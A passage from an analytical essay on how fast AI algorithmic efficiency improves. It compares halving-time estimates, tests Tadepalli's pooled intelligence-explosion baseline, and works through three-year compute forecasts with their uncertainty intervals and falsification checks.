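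A second group of estimates agrees about as closely, but on a much slower rate. Hernandez and Brown's experiments with image recognition gave a halving time of 16 months. The NanoGPT speedrun gives about 17 months over seven years, before adjusting for better data. The experiment that combined old and new text with old and new training recipes gave 18 months. In all three, people trained models to a fixed target instead of inferring the rate from models that companies chose to build. Agreement among three estimates isn't enough to establish a rate, since it would support both 7 months and 17.

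This second match fails some of the same tests, because the three estimates cover different periods and different tasks: recognizing photographs, predicting text and answering questions. The rate they agree on may also be too slow for leading models, because the experiments leave out post-training and many gains that appear only at large scale. Still, these studies avoid the problem that Whitfill identified, so forecasters shouldn't dismiss them merely because the faster numbers are better known.

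Ho's argument holds up better under these tests than the agreement near seven months, because he claims less. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", declines to defend 3× or any other exact rate, and gives a very wide range. To support progress of several times per year, the estimates only need to be high, even if they differ, and most of them are high. The main threat to his conclusion is a shared error that makes many of them too high, such as one caused by training models for the benchmarks or by the selection problem. The experiments that found slower progress leave that possibility open.

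### What happens when a forecast pools the estimates

These questions have practical consequences in Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli writes that the price-based rate is close to the rate for training, "so the training-side and inference-side measurements of fixed-task efficiency agree", and puts both into the weighted average that forms the model's baseline:

½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92 log points per year

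The 1.17 comes from the price study, the 0.99 from the language study, the 0.92 in brackets from image recognition, and the 0.09 from the scale-independent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Dividing the average by 0.86, the growth of research labour, gives the ratio of 1.07. An intelligence explosion requires a ratio above 1.

We can see how much each estimate matters by leaving it out and rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The last column applies a normal approximation to Tadepalli's simulations, which reproduces the 56% in the paper:

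| Estimates in the average | Pooled rate (log points per year) | Ratio to research growth | Simulations with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Without the price estimate | 0.67 | 0.78 | 26% |
| Without the language study | 0.90 | 1.05 | 54% |
| Without image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Without the scale-independent gains | 1.08 | 1.26 | 69% |
| Price estimate alone | 1.17 | 1.36 | 74% |

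The ratio is above 1 only because of the price estimate. The language study's well-known 8-month estimate hardly affects it. The price estimate's own problems therefore matter more than its agreement with the training rate. It is based on 35 price points for open-weight models on one science test, and the decline disappears when models that didn't set records are included.

Medical researchers who combine several trials have a standard way of checking whether an average makes sense. They measure heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what the studies' own error bars would produce. The usual calculation gives each estimate a weight *w* equal to 1 divided by its squared standard deviation, and adds up the squared distances from the weighted average:

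Q = Σ w × (estimate − average)²

If all the studies measure the same quantity, Q should be about the number of studies minus one. I² is the share of Q above that expected value, or zero if Q is lower.

For the price, language and image estimates, with the intervals that Tadepalli uses, Q is about 0.17, when we would expect about 2. I² is therefore zero, but this doesn't establish that the estimates are consistent, because with three imprecise studies the check would miss all but very large differences. A Q this low would occur only about 8% of the time if the three were independent estimates of one rate, so here too they are closer together than we would expect from their error bars.

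Adding the 0.09 estimate, with the error bar Tadepalli assigns it, raises I² above 80%. In a medical review, researchers who saw a figure that high would usually ask why the studies differ before averaging them. Here they differ because the 0.09 deliberately excludes the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which supplied most of the gains in that study, while the other estimates include gains of that kind. Whether to include the 0.09 depends on the question. An intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on ever larger training runs, which is a reason to keep it. But the 0.09 measures training, not inference, so it isn't the right rate for the model either.

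Tadepalli's pooled uncertainty leaves out this disagreement because the spread of the pooled rate is a weighted average of the spreads within each study. It would be the same if all four studies had given identical central estimates. If the four estimates are instead treated as separate possibilities with the same weights, a rough calculation puts the ratio above 1 in about 57% of cases, almost the same as before. But a sixth of the cases now have a ratio near 0.1, where efficiency progress would fall far short of the level required for an explosion.

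The language study's interval also makes the pool look more precise than it should. Tadepalli uses the preprint's 4.5 to 14.3 months and applies the same relative uncertainty to the 0.09. Using the later version's pooled interval for both would widen the 95% range for the ratio from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.3–3.4. The chance that the ratio exceeds 1 would stay near one half because the central estimate is close to 1.

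Tadepalli acknowledges these weaknesses, calling the data "individually weak and also somewhat cobbled together". The weaknesses matter because the efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The choice of estimate also changes the policy advice. Tadepalli calculates that, in the model, a government could prevent an explosion by holding efficiency progress about 6% below its baseline rate. If the price estimate alone is right, the reduction would have to be about 27%. If the other three are a better guide, efficiency is already improving too slowly for an explosion, so the government would not need a limit.

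## Extend the trend into a forecast

All these estimates describe the past. A forecast also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue, and any error in the rate compounds every year. Anyone extending a halving time should therefore choose a rate that fits the question, calculate the forecast across the rate's whole uncertainty interval, state what has to continue for the trend to hold, and decide beforehand which result would count against the forecast.

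### Match the rate to the question

Three common questions need three different rates:

| Question | Rate to start from | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute will it take to reproduce today's capability? | A catch-up rate for training: an 8-month halving time for perplexity, often faster for benchmark scores | Larger training runs, better data, strong models to learn from |
| What will it cost to use? | The fall in price at fixed quality, with hardware gains left in | Competition between providers, cheaper chips, better small models |
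| What would better methods add if compute stood still? | 0.09 to 0.45 log points per year, from controlled experiments | New ideas and better text |

Customers benefit from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so a forecast of the prices they will pay should use Gundlach and colleagues' raw decline of 4.6× per year, not the hardware-adjusted 3.2×. Over three years, the raw rate gives a 97-fold fall in price. Extending their 90% interval the same way gives 11× to 900×, and Zhu's market-wide index gives less than 5×.

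The very fast price trends can't plausibly be extended for long. If prices fell 900× per year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a $1 million bill would shrink to about a seventh of a cent in three years.

The fast end of the interval matters more to a regulator, because underestimating the pace of catch-up leads to a threshold too high to cover some dangerous models. A company that has budgeted for falling prices should worry more about the slow end, since prices may fall less quickly than it planned.

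### Three years at 8 months

If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/h). Take a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and suppose a forecaster wants to know what an equally good model will need in three years. The 8-month estimate from Ho and colleagues has two published intervals, 5 to 14 months in the preprint and 2 to 22 months in the later version:

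| Halving time (months) | Halvings in three years | Total reduction | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 262,000× | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5 | 7.2 | 147× | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 8 | 4.5 | 23× | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 14 | 2.6 | 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 22 | 1.6 | 3× | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

Quoting only the 23× leaves out most of what this table contains. The ratio between the fast and slow ends of an interval grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. For the preprint's interval, the ratio is 2.9 after one year and 25 after three. For the later interval, it is 44 after one year and 84,000 after three.

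This gives a simple way to decide how far to extend a trend. Suppose a decision requires a forecast whose fast and slow ends differ by no more than a factor of 100. The preprint's interval allows extending the trend a little over four years, while the later, better-supported interval allows about 15 months.

Other knowledge can narrow the range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used 20 tokens of text per parameter in its ablations, following the Chinchilla recommendation. At that ratio, 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 560 million parameters on 11 billion tokens. It seems very unlikely that such a small model, trained on so little text, could match one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, so a forecaster can reasonably give the 262,000× reduction very little weight and say so. The slow end, a threefold reduction in three years, is harder to dismiss because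 it is within the range that controlled experiments have found.

Even the wide interval covers only uncertainty about the average rate between 2012 and 2023. The rate between now and 2029 could differ from that average even if the fit were exact.

### Hold compute fixed

Now suppose that nobody can use more compute for training than they use today, because of a treaty, a shortage of chips or a lack of money. The 8-month trend is a poor guide to this case, since it comes from a period in which training runs grew quickly. Two sets of experiments offer a better starting point:

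| Source of the gain | Annual factor | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent changes to methods, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09× | 1.3× |
| Newer training recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24× | 1.9× |
| Newer recipes and newer text at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 3.9× |
| The 8-month trend, for comparison | 2.83× | 23× |

The first row is Tadepalli's rate of 0.09 log points per year, a halving time of about 8 years. That rate is based on a total gain of 2.6×, which is close to the product of two numbers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: 2× for mixture-of-experts, taken from the literature, and a combined saving of 1.3× from the Transformer changes the team tested. Nearly three quarters of the rate, on the log scale, therefore depends on a figure that the team did not measure.

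Better training text explains most of the difference between 1.3× and 3.9×, because the 0.09 figure excludes it. The two rates are also measured differently, the first by prediction error and the second by test scores. The higher rate is the better choice for a forecast that assumes text will keep improving, but a gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not carry over to a developer whose fixed compute budget is a million times larger.

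Neither rate covers post-training, because both experiments stopped once a model had learned to predict text. A post-training gain as large as the 10× estimated for early reasoning models would turn the 3.9× into 39×. But nobody knows whether another such gain will arrive within three years, and a developer with a fixed total supply of chips would have to take the extra computation for inference from other uses.

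Large improvements arrive unevenly, which a smooth annual rate doesn't show. A three-year period could easily contain one change as important as the Transformer or none, and a forecast based on the average would be wrong in both cases.

### What slower compute growth would change

Forecasters are most likely to face a case in which compute keeps growing, but more slowly than in the past decade. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation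 of chips.

Extending the sixfold growth of 2023 for three years would have given a factor of 216, while growth of 2.5× per year gives 16. Epoch AI's figure for total computing capacity, 3.3× per year since 2022, gives 36, which is higher than 16 because the period includes the 2023 surge.

If much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on scale, slower growth in compute also slows that progress. For example, an unchanging Transformer design gains 63% per year on an LSTM when compute grows 4.1× per year. If compute grew 2.5× per year, the gain would be about 37%, and the halving time would rise from 17 months to 26. Gundlach's team adds that slower growth could delay discoveries, since a method that helps only in large training runs may look unimpressive in small tests.

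Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They assume that research on algorithms is limited mainly by the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing λ/β times as fast, with both rates in log points. If the growth rate of E halves, so does the growth rate of A.

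Under this rule, the 8-month halving time would lengthen to 12 months if compute growth slowed to 2.5× per year. Compute for notable models grew by 1.41 log points per year, and 2.5× per year is 0.92 log points. Algorithmic progress would slow in the same proportion, from 1.04 log points per year to 0.68, and the three-year reduction would be 7.6× instead of 23×.

Under the same equation, efficiency would keep improving if experimental compute stopped growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Starting from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 1.265 log points per year, efficiency would rise 4.8-fold in three years if β were 1 and 2.9-fold if β were 2, two values chosen only as examples. It would rise 44-fold if the original pace continued.

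The model assumes there will be no intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and this assumption matters more every month. Whitfill and colleagues say that it is contestable and that the model applies only until such an explosion begins.

Chip sales are also not a reliable measure of the leading laboratories' compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (You) estimates that compute spending is rising by 4× per year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Since a dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, their computing power may be growing by 4.5× to 6× per year, with no clear sign of the slowdown seen in chip sales.

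A company can grow its computing power faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the total. If a company starts with 5% of the world's AI computing power and grows 5× per year while the total grows 2.5×, its share doubles every year. It would reach 40% after three years and 80% after four, and in the fifth year the company would need more chips than exist. Epoch AI argues that overall construction would have to speed up for scaling to continue, which would be difficult when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion per year.

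A forecast also depends on when a slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, AI agents complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

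### Decide what would count against the forecast

A forecaster who chooses the test after seeing the result can explain away almost any outcome. For the model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, the preprint's interval implies that by December 2029 someone should be able to match it with between 6.8 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If several developers try to build an efficient model of that quality and none does so with less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the trend was slower than the interval allows. The test needs a named benchmark and a limit on inference compute, and the forecaster has to say in advance whether distilled models count.

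The later interval is much harder to contradict, because only a reduction of less than 3× would fall below it and no plausible result would exceed its upper end. The data justify this width, but a forecast this wide is of little use to a planner.

An earlier check is possible after one year, when the preprint's interval implies a requirement of 1.9 × 10²⁴ to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This range is so narrow that a twofold error in an outsider's estimate of training compute could determine whether the forecast appears to hold, so a single miss is a reason to recheck the data before abandoning the trend.

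Epoch AI's capability index can be used to test a published trend in public. The trend for reasoning models is a rise of 14 points per year. A line with that slope, drawn through the record scores that Epoch AI lists up to June 2026, reaches about 168 in early November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on November 9. That is about 6 points, or five months of progress, above the line.

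Epoch AI recently changed how it calculates the index, but the change moved the scores of strong models by only about 1 point on average, too little to explain the gap. Still, Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point" and don't conclude that AI is now speeding up its own development. A forecaster should probably keep 14 points per year as the central estimate, widen the range upwards, and see whether the next few records also land above the trend line.

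Scores on the index have already departed from one trend. In September 2024 the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 133. Extending the older trend of 6 points per year from there would have given a forecast of about 145 for November 2026, but the actual record was 29 points higher. A new kind of model had changed the rate, and no confidence interval calculated from the older models would have accounted for that change.

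A rising index cannot confirm a halving time, however, because scores also rise when developers use more compute. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### A forecast from 2020

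*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an online post from 2020, extended three trends to 2030. For algorithms, the author started from OpenAI's 16-month halving time for image recognition. Applied to machine learning in general, that rate would give about a 160× improvement by the end of the decade, which the author widened to a range of 100× to 1,000×. The author also expected training budgets to grow by 1,000× to 10,000× and hardware to improve by 8× to 13×. Multiplied together, these ranges gave 800,000× to 130 million× more effective compute than in 2020.

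The forecast for raw compute was too low. Multiplying the forecast gains from budgets and hardware gives a total increase of 8,000× to 130,000× by 2030. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading models has already grown by about 10,000× since 2020, so it entered that range several years early. Three more years of growth at 2.5× per year would bring the increase to about 156,000×, slightly above the top of the range.

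The post did handle one trend carefully. OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The author calculated that, without better hardware, such runs would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2025. Since no company could pay that much, the author did not extend the trend and instead estimated future budgets from what companies might spend. Many forecasts of algorithmic progress would improve if forecasters also asked what has to continue for the trend to hold.

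The algorithmic part of the forecast has no clear score because the post didn't specify a task, level of performance or amount of compute, and different choices support opposite verdicts. At 16 months per halving, efficiency should have improved about 23× in six years. If the 8-month rate for perplexity has held since 2020, the gain is over 500× and the forecast was far too cautious. If the right comparison is a small, fixed amount of compute, where efficiency improved by 1.57× per year, the gain is about 15× and the forecast was slightly too optimistic.

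The range was also narrower than the evidence justified. Over ten years, 100× to 1,000× corresponds to halving times of 18 to 12 months, but the post listed faster gains, including the translation result with its 6-month halving time.

One commenter objected that speeding up a task is much easier once someone has solved it, and that improvements tuned to one collection of photographs may not help elsewhere. Another distinguished doing known things more efficiently from exploring new ones, which resembles the later distinction between catch-up and frontier progress. The author told the first commenter that they would give algorithmic progress less weight from then on, and a note in the post records that they became less confident about it.

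### Report one estimate

A reader can check a forecast only if the estimate behind it comes with the quantity it measures, the period, the interval, its dependence on compute and the choices that could change it. All of this fits in a short paragraph. For the 8-month halving time, it might read:

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. If the trend continues for three years, that interval implies that the compute needed will fall by a factor of between 3 and 262,000. They fitted the rate to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and it does not cover post-training. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1× per year, and later experiments suggest that much of the efficiency gain depends on that growth, so progress with fixed compute may be much slower. Counting repeated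 training text differently changes the preferred formula's halving time from 6.1 months to as little as 1.7. The estimate could also be too high or too low if the quality of a laboratory's methods is correlated with the size of its models.
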